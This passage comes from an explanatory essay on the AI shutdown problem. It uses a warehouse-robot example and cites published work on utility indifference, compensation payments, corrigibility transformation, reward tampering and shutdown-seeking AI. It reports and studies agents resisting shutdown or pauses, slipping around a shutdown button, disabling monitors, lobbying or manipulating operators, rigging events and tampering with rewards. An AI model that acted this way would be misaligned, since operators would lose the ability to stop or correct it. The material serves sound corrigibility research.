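The deduction of 5 points has a different purpose from the survival penalty, though it may surprise a designer who only meant to remove something like a fear of death and expected shutdown to carry no penalty at all. The survival penalty is 20 points whatever the robot expects, and it makes shutdown worse than continuing. The deduction makes shutdown exactly as bad as continuing, so it disappears if the robot's prospects improve. If the depleted robot could spend two steps on a charger and earn 5 points over the shift, it would receive 5 points at shutdown instead of losing 5.

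The deduction also appears only because the exemption was applied first. With the 20-point survival penalty in place, the depleted robot's compensation is +15. Once the exemption removes that penalty, the same calculation gives −5.

The deduction affects the robot's choices while it is still on, when it compares a future with a shutdown to one without. In training, the program would add the −5 to the reward for the robot's last step, so that the robot learned not to expect shutdown to bring relief.

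Some designers might prefer a compromise that compensates the robot for shutdown when its value of continuing is positive and otherwise leaves its score unchanged. This would make the charged robot indifferent, but the depleted robot would still gain 5 points from shutdown. Soares and colleagues consider such an incentive potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might do harm to get someone else to press it.

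For a robot with a level penalty and no reward for work, continuing is never worth more than 0, so compensation added to the exemption can never be positive.

When reward is drive reduction, the compensation can be positive or negative. The agent whose drive was about to fall from 6 to 1 would have received a reward of 5 by continuing. If the programmer freezes the drive at shutdown, the agent gets no reward from drive reduction, so the compensation is 5. If the programmer sets the drive to zero, the agent already gets a reward of 6, so the compensation is −1. The total is 5 either way, so the programmer's choice, which reversed the agent's incentives under the exemption, makes no difference under utility indifference.

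### Estimating the value of continuing

The exemption is attractive mainly because it requires only a signal that a human caused the shutdown. Compensation also requires an estimate of the reward the agent would have received without the shutdown. An engineer can calculate this for a warehouse robot with ten steps left and a constant charge, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a household robot that will face months of chores, visitors and worn-out parts.

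The estimate must also use the agent's own beliefs, even if they are wrong. Suppose the operator knows that no more crates are coming. The charged robot's remaining shift is then worth −3, but the robot doesn't know this and still expects 7. If it knows that the operator will base the payment on the true value, it expects to lose 10 points by being switched off and has a reason to resist. Armstrong and O'Rourke state the general rule that their indifference methods must use the agent's probabilities where these differ from the true ones. They also extend the idea of compensation to agents whose goals change while they keep running.

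An imperfect estimate may be better than none. If the payment is half a point too high or too low, the charged robot has a half-point reason to seek or avoid shutdown, compared with a 7-point reason under the exemption. But the error could be large, and an overestimate of more than 7 points would give the robot a stronger incentive than the exemption does, in the opposite direction.

Many reinforcement learning programs already keep a running estimate of future reward, which might seem to provide the number for free. However, an estimate learned from shifts that sometimes end in shutdown includes the effect of those shutdowns. If an operator switches off the charged robot at the start of half its shifts, the robot earns an average of 3.5 under the exemption, only half of what it should receive as compensation. One way to correct this is to pay out the running estimate itself at each shutdown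 and let the program learn from the result. The estimate x then settles where

x = 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × x

which gives x = 7. The same method works in this simple case for any chance of shutdown below 1. If the operator switches the robot off at the start of every shift, the equation becomes x = x, which any number satisfies. The program then has no evidence about what an uninterrupted shift is worth.

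Armstrong foresaw a similar difficulty in his own formula. If the machine becomes certain of the outcome beforehand, it has to estimate the value of worlds it considers impossible, which means dividing zero by zero. This was another reason he preferred a quantum measurement. A robot that sees the operator's hand on the switch could easily run into this problem.

Holtman ran into this problem in the car factory, where the agent could often predict the press with certainty, so the formula of Soares and colleagues required the expected utility given an event of zero probability. When Holtman had the simulator use zero for the undefined term, the agent went back to lobbying for a later press. He notes that no other constant would have worked. His own version of the compensating term drops the condition. At the moment of the press, it compares the reward the agent could get from its current state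 under its normal reward function with what it could get under its shutdown reward function. With this term, the agent did no lobbying at any of the five levels of influence he reports, including one at which a single lobbying action could move the press by five steps.

Holtman warns that if people choose the payment when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them over the amount. He credits Armstrong's later work with the idea that the agent can calculate the payment itself at that moment. In 2010, Armstrong had thought that an AI would be much better than humans at sorting possible worlds into the groups his formula needs, but that leaving the task to it was potentially dangerous, especially if it was improving itself at the same time. He suggested that people could check the result using a simpler version of the AI's utility function. For any group of histories they could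 tell apart, the expected utility should be the same with and without the explosion.

### Paying too late

Compensation can be the right size when the agent receives it and still leave a reason to avoid shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows this with a small game between a human and an AI system. The system can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 to the human half the time and −50 the other half. The human knows which value applies and gives instructions. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign in the system's reward, so it values the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. A system with this error takes the risky option whatever the human recommends.

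The error coincides with the bad outcome in 5% of games, and losing 50 in those games lowers the human's average by 2.5. The human can earn at most 2 in any game, so the average is negative unless the human can stop the faulty system.

Carey therefore adds a "button state" on the way to the risky option, where the human can order a shutdown that the system must obey. The system can also take a route that bypasses this state. He compares several payments for shutting down, assuming that the human plays as well as possible:

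| Payment for shutdown | Effect of bypassing the button | What the faulty system does | Human's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | bypasses the button | negative |
| 100 | none | shuts down | 0 |
| Compensation | costs 0.01 | accepts shutdown | 0.9 |
| Compensation | gains 0.01 | bypasses the button | negative |

The payment of 100 fails because it also leads systems with the correct reward to shut down without doing anything useful. Compensation works in the third row, where the human recommends the safe option and orders a shutdown if the system reaches the button state. Correct systems earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

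In the last row, the compensation fails because of its timing. It equals what the system expects once it has reached the button state. In the bad case, the faulty system expects 54 from that state, so it receives 54 if it is shut down, but it can get 54.01 by going around the button. The compensation leaves out the 0.01 the system gave up by going to the button state. Carey considers a small gain from avoiding the button just as realistic as a small loss, since a system might find another use for the button's parts or computing power.

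The warehouse robot could face the same choice if the operator waits in the main aisle with a remote switch and a side aisle saves the robot 0.01 points. The main aisle is worth 7 to the charged robot whether or not the operator presses the switch, and the side aisle is worth 7.01. The robot takes the side aisle because the route is slightly better, as it would if it expected no shutdown, but the operator loses the chance to stop it.

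Carey suggests instead giving the system the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown, which is 54.01 in the bad case. The two routes are then worth the same, so the reward no longer determines which one the system takes. Letting the human break ties would settle the matter, but a system that is always kept indifferent would face a tie whenever its action could affect the chance of shutdown. It would have to defer to the human each time, which defeats the purpose of building an autonomous system. Carey does not solve this problem.

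Holtman found much the same behaviour in his simulation but is less worried by it. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised car production by 1%, and left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1%. He concludes that designers should make sure tampering always leaves the agent worse off, which he thinks is usually not very difficult.

Compensation does greatly reduce the penalty needed to keep the robot out of the side aisle. If the operator is certain to press the switch in the main aisle, an exempt robot needs a penalty of more than 7.01, while a compensated robot needs one just over 0.01. The designer still has to think of every route, though, which was also Thornley's worry about penalties for touching the switch. Soares and colleagues share this worry and compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the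 heating coil.

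## How should a temporary pause or a change of drives be treated?

A permanent shutdown ends the robot's rewards, but a paused robot resumes earning them when it restarts. During the pause, its battery drains and its work shift continues. If the exemption cancels penalties only while the robot is off, the pause still affects its rewards after it restarts. A change to the robot's drives also has lasting effects, because its later rewards will depend on the new drives.

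### Waking up with a lower battery

Suppose the warehouse robot's set point is 80, its drive is the distance between its charge and the set point, and its only reward is drive reduction. Its charge is 60, so its drive is 20. A charger adds 10 points per step. With γ = 0.9, recharging earns the robot discounted rewards of 10 now and 9 one step later, for a total of 19.

An operator pauses the robot, and its battery falls to 30 before it wakes. The exemption sets the reward to zero at every step of the pause. When the robot wakes, however, the program compares the last recorded drive, 20, with the current drive, 50, and gives a reward of −30. The robot can recover this loss on the charger, but recharging takes several steps, so discounting reduces the 50 points it earns there to about 41. This leaves a total of 11 instead of 19. A pause that emptied the battery would leave a total of about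 −3. The robot therefore has a reason to resist pauses, especially long ones.

The loss comes from discounting and from having too little time to recharge. Without discounting, a robot with time to recharge fully would end up with 20 whether or not anyone had paused it. If its shift ended two steps after the pause ended, it would end up with −10.

A level penalty has a similar effect without the sudden −30. Ignoring discounting, the robot would incur a penalty of 10 going from 60 to 80 and 100 going from 30 to 80.

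A designer could restart the accounting at the new charge, restore the old charge before waking the robot, or compensate the robot when it wakes. The totals below assume that discounting stops during the pause.

| Treatment of the pause | Robot's total | Compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the paused steps only | 11 | loses 8 |
| Restart the accounting at 30 | 41 | gains 22 |
| Restore the charge to 60 | 19 | no difference |
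| Pay compensation on waking | 19 | no difference |

Restarting the accounting after a pause is the easiest option to program, but it removes the robot's reason to resist pauses and gives it a larger reason to seek them. The program no longer penalises the fall from 60 to 30, but it still rewards the robot for recharging. Yoshida and colleagues mention a link between homeostatic rewards and reward shaping, a technique that gives an agent extra reward for progress. Shaping is safe when an agent loses as much reward by going backwards as it gains by going forwards, because it then can't gain reward by going in circles. A restart breaks this balance. Ignoring discounting, a robot that repeatedly fell from 60 to 30 during a pause and then recharged to 60 would gain 30 points each time. Its reward log would record the recharges but not the energy lost.

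Restoring the charge keeps the rewards correct without any adjustment, but somebody has to restore every variable that the drive tracks. It also doesn't make up for the lost time. If discounting continues during a ten-step pause, the 19 points shrink to 6.6. The charged robot of the earlier examples, which earned 0.7 per step, would lose 2.8 points in a four-step pause even if its charge were fully restored. Restoring the charge also prevents the robot from learning that pauses drain its battery.

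Compensation can cover lost time and unfinished work as well. It gives the robot, once, the difference between the reward it expected without the pause and the reward it can expect now. If the program has already given the robot −30, the compensation is 8. If the program has restarted the accounting, the compensation is −22. Because the robot receives this only once, it still gets 10 for each step on the charger and has the same reason to recharge. But its total reward no longer shows whether the pause did any damage, so an operator who wants to check would have to record the compensation separately. As with shutdown, the compensation also depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the interruption.

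When it is practical, restoring the charge and compensating only for lost time seems best, because the estimate then has less to cover.

### Moving the set point

Now suppose the operator leaves the robot running and changes its set point while the battery's charge stays at 60. Lowering the set point from 80 to 50 cuts the drive from 20 to 10, which a drive-reduction agent counts as a gain of 10. Raising it from 80 to 100 increases the drive from 20 to 40, which the agent counts as a loss of 20.

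The exemption could set the reward to zero at the moment of the change, but the robot would still earn different rewards afterwards. With a set point of 100, it can earn a reward for 40 points of recharging. With a set point of 50, it can earn only 10, by letting its battery run down. If its charge can rise or fall by 10 points per step and γ = 0.9, the totals are:

| New set point | Change counted | Change exempt |
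|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 (no change) | 19 | 19 |
| 100 | 14.4 | 34.4 |

The robot slightly prefers the lower set point when the change is counted, but prefers the higher one much more strongly when the change is exempt. The exemption makes the problem worse because it removes the jump in the drive, which was offsetting most of the difference in later rewards. Without discounting, the jump would offset all of that difference, and the robot would get 20 in every row of the middle column.

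Under a level penalty, the robot prefers the lower set point. Ignoring discounting, it loses nothing with a set point of 50, 10 with a set point of 80 and 60 with a set point of 100. Exempting only the step at which the change happens would make little difference.

Set points can also move without human intervention. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes simulated agents in which a stress signal, modelled on the hormone cortisol, shifts the set point for energy. A surprised agent raised its set point and ate more, then lowered it again as it learned about its world, which improved its long-term regulation. The reward program for such an agent needs a rule for moving set points even if no operator ever changes one.

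All the totals so far score each step by the set point in force at that step. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains why this can give an agent a reason to alter its own reward. Its example is a small grid world where the user wants diamonds but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the mistake, or change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that scores each step by the reward function in force at that step makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both.

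A designer can instead have the agent judge its whole future by its present reward function. If the agent also accounts for how a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The warehouse robot would likewise resist having its set point changed to 50 or 100. Judged by the old set point of 80, and ignoring discounting, continuing unchanged is worth 20. With a set point of 50, the robot would drain its battery to 50, which is worth −10. With a set point of 100, it would charge past 80 to 100, which is worth 0.

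An agent that plans as though it will always act on its current reward function has no such reason to resist. In the grid world, it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar dilemma in AI systems that serve people with changing preferences. A system that is scored at each step by the person's current preferences can score higher by making those preferences easier to satisfy, while one that is scored by the person's initial preferences may prevent them from changing. The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. A battery's set point is a simpler case because the operator, unlike the person in the paper's examples, has clear authority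 to choose it.

### Paying for a change of reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a payment to make an agent pursue one reward function, R, until a given time and another, R′, afterwards. They call this a seamless transition. Just after the change, the agent receives a single corrective reward:

C = V\*(R) − V(R′, π)

V\*(R) is the best expected value the agent could achieve from that point under the old reward function. V(R′, π) is the value it expects under the new one if it follows its own policy, π. Utility indifference gives the agent the same kind of compensating reward at shutdown.

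Suppose the exemption sets the reward at the moment of the change to zero. The robot could have earned 19 with the old set point and will earn 10 with a set point of 50, so its corrective reward is 9. With a set point of 100 it will earn 34.4, so the corrective reward is −15.4. It expects a total of 19 in both cases, so it has no reason to seek or avoid either change. Without the exemption, the jump in the drive would have given it 10 and −20, which are close to these corrective rewards and would be exactly right without discounting. Exempting the change therefore removes most of the needed correction, which the designer then has to restore.

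Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with this payment acts optimally for R until the change and for R′ after it. Before the change, the value the agent expects from R′ cancels against the second term of the payment, leaving only V\*(R). After the change, the agent has already received the payment and can't affect it, so only R′ matters.

One example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses a point if a human check finds a mistake, which rarely happens, and gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it adds up the two rewards, it gives everybody a wristband, because this earns an average of 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough. The corrective reward cancels the benefit of the extra wristbands, so the robot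 judges age as well as it can at the door and still serves drinks to people with wristbands later.

The warehouse robot would likewise charge towards 80 until its set point changed, then let its battery run down to 50, even if the operator had announced the change two steps earlier. It neither resists the new set point nor prepares for it.

The corrective term requires two estimates, one for each reward function. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would lose nothing by deleting this term, which matters if the agent can rewrite itself.

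### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's method in *Corrigibility Transformation* does not require estimating the new goal's value. It converts a goal into a version that accepts updates, including shutdown and changes of goal. The first step is to let the agent refuse updates without penalty. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an informal account of the method, Hudson compares this step to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

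Every action then has two versions, one that refuses any update that arrives and one that accepts it. Let Q(a, refuse) be the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took action a and refused updates. The new reward is

R_C(a, refuse) = Q(a, refuse)
R_C(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ

where δ is a small positive bonus. The program gives this reward as soon as the agent chooses an action, before the agent carries it out. The agent cares only about the reward for its present choice (its discount factor is 0), but it can still act sensibly over the long term because Q already includes the later consequences.

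Suppose the operator may send the warehouse robot a new set point by radio. The robot can recharge at once, or first spend a step unplugging its receiver, which reduces the value of recharging from 19 to 17.1. With δ = 1, its rewards are:

| | Refuse the update | Accept the update |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge at once | 19 | 20 |
| Unplug the receiver first | 17.1 | 18.1 |

Unplugging the receiver wastes a step, since the robot could simply refuse the update. Refusing forfeits the bonus, so the robot recharges and accepts the update, whether the new set point is 50 or 100. It gets the same bonus if no update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. The method could handle a pause the same way. The robot would value each action as though it had refused the pause, so the drop to 30 would not count against accepting the pause.

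Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no reason to avoid updates sent through approved channels, and that it performs as well as the original goal until an update arrives. The performance result assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. The proof also covers only goals that place no intrinsic value on the agent's goal or survival. A survival penalty for human shutdown appears to violate this condition, so exempting human shutdown could be a useful first step. A drive that looks up the current set point may also violate it, but a drive that always uses 80 would not.

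The method doesn't stop an agent from avoiding an update by accident. The robot still takes the side aisle if it is worth 0.01 more than the main aisle, where the operator is waiting. Hudson acknowledges that such side effects can block updates, and advises ensuring that disrupting the update channels leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

Training must also include some real refusals so that the agent can learn the value of refusing. A reader of *Defining corrigible and useful goals* objected that this seemed feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that starting with a model that already understands the world would shorten the process, and that training any advanced agent outside a simulation raises the same difficulty.

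*Corrigibility Transformation* reports two experiments in grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross a tile that requested shutdown 90% of the time, and it could press a button to disable the tile. Across 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests, and in 92% with a second version of the layout. None of the four alternatives reached 10%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown disabled the tile instead in 62.5% of tests in one layout and 80% in the other.

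The other experiment is closer to a change of set point. The agent earned a reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted 95 to 98% of updates, compared with about 5% for standard agents. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, but agents given that reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit.

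These results support the theory in simple settings, though some of the alternatives may have failed because they were badly trained. In the shutdown experiment, one group of agents received a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal, yet accepted shutdown in only 9% of tests. Those agents had not learned to collect the larger reward, perhaps because their early training consisted entirely of actions that refused shutdown.

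Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt, and they were far less likely to disable a monitor that could shut them down. The prompt told them not to disable it, so this mostly shows that they followed the instruction. Hudson leaves training a language model on the transformed reward to future work.

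## Can the agent gain by provoking an exempt shutdown?

An agent can gain by provoking an exempt shutdown if it would otherwise incur a penalty. The exemption also gives the agent a reason to take more risks, because it keeps the reward if a gamble succeeds, while human intervention cancels most of the loss if the gamble fails.

### A shortcut with a rescue

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut that earns 6 points in extra deliveries but has a 0.4 chance of leaving it too far from a charger. If that happens, its battery runs flat, and it loses 20 points to the survival penalty and 3 to lost work. The shortcut's expected value is 6 − 0.4 × 23 = −3.2, so the robot keeps to its usual route.

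Now suppose an operator watches the battery levels and always pauses a robot that is about to run flat. The robot still loses 3 points of work, but the exemption cancels the 20-point penalty. The shortcut is now worth 6 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, so the robot takes it. Even if the operator is unreliable, the robot gains from the shortcut as long as it expects a rescue in more than 40% of the cases where it needs one.

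The pause really does prevent a flat battery, so this isn't simply cheating. The shortcut would be a sensible choice if rescues took no effort, but somebody has to walk across the warehouse and fetch the robot, and the robot's reward leaves out that effort. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks because someone else bears part of the loss.

A designer could deduct points from the robot for each rescue, and a deduction of more than 12 points would deter it from taking the shortcut. But a deduction for human pauses is still a survival penalty. If it applied to every pause, the charged robot (c = 0.3) would gain at least 19 points by preventing one, instead of 7.

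Compensation removes the gain without this side effect. Once the robot is in trouble, continuing is worth −23, so compensation makes a pause at that point worth −23 too.

| If the robot gets into trouble | Cost of trouble | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps | 23 | −3.2 |
| Exempt pause | 3 | 4.8 |
| Exempt pause with a fee of 12 | 15 | 0 |
| Pause with compensation | 23 | −3.2 |

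The compensated robot plans as though nobody will rescue it. This makes it too cautious when a rescue would take little effort, but it no longer takes risks whose burden falls on the operator.

### Arranging to be stopped after bad luck

The compensation has this effect only if it reflects the robot's situation at the moment of the pause. Soares and colleagues' formula instead uses the normal utility the agent expects given its first action and no button press. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut and the operator pauses it whenever it gets into trouble, and only then. The shortcut then works in every shift without a pause, and those shifts are worth 6. The formula raises the value of the paused shifts to 6 as well, so the robot has a stronger reason to take the shortcut than it had under the exemption.

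Soares and colleagues demonstrate the flaw with a coin toss that gives an agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The agent would also have a reason to dismantle any device that pressed the button after good news.

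They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. The payment would then depend on what would have happened to this agent without the press, instead of on the average over all cases without a press. Holtman's version appears to do this, because it values the agent's current state when the press comes, and it would give the robot in trouble −23.

### Which stops count as human?

The exemption relies on a signal indicating that a human caused the stop. A warehouse robot can stop for many reasons, and misclassifying any of them changes which stops it has a reason to avoid.

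| Cause of the stop | If the exemption applies | If the exemption does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's decision | Intended treatment | The robot has 20 more points to gain by resisting |
| Accident, such as a forklift collision | The robot has little reason to avoid forklifts | Intended treatment |
| Flat battery | The robot has little reason to recharge in time | Intended treatment |
| Outsider, such as a thief | The robot has little reason to avoid thieves | The robot resists outsiders and anyone it mistakes for one |
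| Automatic safety stop | The robot can rely on the stop and drive carelessly | The robot gains by avoiding hazards, but also by blinding the sensor |
| Stop the robot brought about | The robot can escape penalties by provoking people | The robot resists people who react to its mistakes |

Occasional random errors do limited damage. If the program misclassifies one in ten operator shutdowns as an accident, the expected penalty is 2 points, and the charged robot's gain from preventing shutdown rises from 7 to 9. Errors the robot can cause are worse. A robot whose battery is about to run out could roll into a walkway where a worker is sure to hit the emergency stop. The sensor would correctly record a human press, and the robot would avoid the 20-point penalty.

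An emergency stop has to work for anyone, including outsiders, so it is probably safer to exempt every press of it and deal with theft by other means, such as locks on the doors. Limiting the exemption to people with a key would exclude thieves, but it would also exclude a visitor who sees the robot heading for a child. The robot could then avoid a 20-point penalty by keeping visitors away from its switch.

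An automatic stop involves no human decision at the time, even though a human designed it. Designers could exempt the stop but penalise the robot for the speed or distance that triggered it. The robot would then have a reason to drive carefully, although it could still gain by interfering with whatever measures its speed.

Stops that the robot causes are the hardest to classify, because operators usually stop a robot in response to something it has done. If an operator presses the switch because the robot is about to hit a colleague, the robot has caused the press in any ordinary sense. Excluding such cases from the exemption would restore the survival penalty when the switch matters most and give the robot a reason to hide its mistakes.

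The designer would have to exclude from the exemption only the stops that the robot had sought, and so would have to define what counts as seeking a stop. Soares and colleagues are sceptical of such rules because a penalty for manipulation gives an agent a reason to search for unusual ways of influencing people that the definition of manipulation doesn't cover. They consider it a mistake to run that search, even if the programmers expect it to fail.

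It is sometimes acceptable for an agent to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops the prohibition on doing so from his version of the shutdown problem, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. A robot that radios a true warning about its battery is also trying to bring about a pause, and the operator would want it to. Under the exemption, a true warning and a staged emergency both save the robot 20 points. With compensation, neither saves it anything, so it has no reason to stage an emergency but also no reason to send the warning.

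### Rigging an event

Armstrong and O'Rourke define precisely what it means for an agent to have influence over an event. They give each event X an indicator, I_X, which is the probability that X happened in a given complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The event is unriggable if its expected value is the same whatever the agent does from any point onwards. In symbols, for every partial history h and any two policies π and π′,

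I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h)

An event is riggable if the robot can change its probability. An operator's pause is riggable because the robot can make it more likely by draining its battery or blocking a walkway, while the toss of a coin the robot can't touch is unriggable.

Their concert robot shows what can go wrong when a reward depends on a riggable event. It gives everyone a wristband so that it can earn more from drinks later. Half the guests are adults, and each guest has a two-thirds chance of looking the right age. The robot loses 1 point each time it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of the guests it doesn't ask, corrects any mistake and deducts a point for it. At the bar, the robot also loses a point if it serves a guest without a wristband.

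If the robot cared only about the points at the door, it would give wristbands to the guests who looked old enough. If it cared only about the points at the bar, it would serve the guests who had wristbands. Each reward leads to the intended behaviour on its own, but their sum does not:

| Expected points per guest | Wristbands for guests who look old enough | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
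| Lost to human checks | 1/300 | 1/200 |
| Earned from drinks | 1/2 | 199/200 |
| Total | 149/300 (about 0.50) | 99/100 |

The robot that judges by looks is wrong a third of the time, and a human catches 1% of its mistakes, so it loses an average of 1/300 per guest. The robot that gives everyone a wristband is wrong half the time, so it loses an average of 1/200 per guest. But it sells a drink to every guest except the 1 in 200 whose wristband a human takes away, which nearly doubles its total.

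The flag that marks a human-caused stop resembles the wristband. The robot can influence whether the flag is set, and the flag determines which reward rule applies.

Making the event unriggable does not rule out every kind of manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The warehouse robot could do something similar if it had a 40% chance of a pause on every shift and could choose the trigger in advance. A random draw would rescue it from 40% of its flat batteries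 on the shortcut, while a low-battery trigger would rescue it from all of them.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward is a fact about the environment that the agent can discover but can't affect.

### Two counterfactual repairs

One way to get this property is Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual, which makes the reward depend on whether an event would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, rather than on whether it did happen. For the concert robot, the default is to check everyone's identification. Under that policy, only adults would have wristbands, so the robot earns its points at the bar by serving adults. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change who is an adult, and the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. The default can be a poor policy,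 such as this one, which loses a point for every guest checked, because the robot never has to follow it.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal somebody writes in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to pursue the goal that people would have written if they had never switched it on, because writing its own goal gives it no information about what theirs would have been.

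They tested the method in a small grid world. An agent could collect money, worth 10 points if its correct career was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if it was medicine. Each move lost it 0.1 points. The agent learned its career by asking a parent. In one version, both parents would have said medicine, and the agent knew this. The standard agent avoided asking because its reward function gave the two careers equal weight until it asked. It went for the money, expecting 4.9 points, but scored −0.1 under the correct reward. The counterfactual agent treated the mother's answer as correct whether or not it had asked her, so it collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

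In the warehouse, the exemption could apply only if the operator would have paused the robot on its usual route. The operator wouldn't have needed to, so a pause on the shortcut would carry the full penalty and the robot would decline the shortcut at −3.2. But if a worker has fallen in the shortcut's aisle and the operator pauses the robot to protect him, that pause isn't exempt either, because the robot wouldn't have met him on its usual route. The robot then has as much reason to resist as it would without the exemption. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the policy counterfactual doesn't suit cases where people want to use the event to control the agent in the actual world.

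Their causal counterfactual does let a real human decision govern the agent. Suppose the agent should follow reward R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it doesn't. The designer finds two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀, and gives the agent

R = I_Y₁ · R₁ + I_Y₀ · R₀

The probability of Y₁ must never exceed the lowest probability of X that the agent could bring about, and the same must hold for Y₀ and the absence of X. So once X is certain, Y₀ is impossible and only R₁ can matter. Each Y must also be independent of the reward it multiplies, and at least one of them must always be possible.

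At the concert, the results of the human checks are suitable events. A drink counts in the robot's favour if a human checked the guest and found valid identification, and against it if a human checked and found none. The robot can't affect either event, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. It still uses the guest's actual wristband to decide whether to serve them. It serves a guest who has one because it can rule out a failed check, after which the human would have taken the wristband away. It refuses a guest without one because it can rule out a successful check.

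A warehouse version could use a device that sets the robot's switch to "pause" on a random 1% of shifts and to "run" on another 1%, whatever the operator wants. The robot earns points only on those shifts, and it can't tell which they are. If the switch is at "pause", only the reward for stopping can apply, so the robot stops. It gains nothing by influencing the operator, because the operator's choices never affect a shift that earns points. The designer could also make forced pauses much rarer than forced runs, so the robot would have little reason to rely on a pause to rescue it when choosing its route.

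This arrangement has drawbacks. The robot would need about fifty times as many shifts to collect the same number of scored ones. The device would also override about one genuine pause in a hundred, which would be unacceptable if someone were lying in the aisle. The warehouse would therefore need a separate way to cut the power. The method also fails if the robot can tamper with the device.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a simpler method for events that are already unriggable, such as a maintenance pause on a randomly chosen day. If the robot receives the same total for every shift with such a pause, those shifts can't affect its choices, so it behaves as though the pause will never happen.

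The repairs don't solve the problem of definition. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, and that avoiding this requires specifying a lot in advance. If the process is "asking a parent", somebody has to define both "asking" and "parent". For the exemption, the designer would have to define "human" and "caused".

### Agents that seek shutdown

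The depleted robot gains from shutdown by accident, because stopping ends its losses. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building in this preference deliberately. They would give an AI the single final goal of being shut down, and people would keep it from reaching that goal until it had done useful work. For example, the shutdown button could sit in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and people could offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill against anyone.

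They argue that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use below some threshold, and train the AI by rewarding it for pressing a button. Shutdown may also be a safer goal to pursue without limit. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it might keep acquiring resources to check again. An AI told to shut down knows it hasn't succeeded while it is still thinking, and it can't do anything further once it has shut down.

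The main objection, which goes back to Soares and colleagues, is that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson separate this into two worries. The manipulation could harm people, or people could shut the AI down so often that it was useless. They imagine an AI that is supposed to produce cute pictures of animals but makes disturbing ones so that its users will turn it off.

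They reply that this failure leaves the AI switched off, so its developers can change its environment and try again. Developers could make misbehaviour less rewarding by shutting the AI down slowly, first cutting its computing power until it could no longer manipulate anyone. If manipulation still made such AIs impractical to deploy, developers could use them only to test their methods, then deploy AIs with other goals. Deployed AIs would then no longer shut down automatically if they became dangerous. They think a decisive objection would have to show that nobody could design suitable obstacles.

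The reply is convincing for unpleasant pictures but less so for an AI that can do lasting damage before anyone shuts it down. Making a threat is usually risky for an agent that benefits from staying on, because people may respond by switching it off, but that response rewards a shutdown-seeking agent. People could agree to shut the AI down at the first sign of trouble, which would remove its reason to do anything worse. But then a small provocation would always get it shut down, and it would have little reason to finish its tasks.

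Goldstein and Robinson also consider more extreme cases. An AI that feared a failed shutdown attempt might try to disempower people first, though they expect it to find a straightforward attempt more reliable. An AI that regarded every copy of itself as the same individual might try to destroy the world to make sure no copy survived. They also warn that an AI seeking only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it was off. This last case is relevant to exempt pauses, because the agent goes back to earning rewards afterwards.

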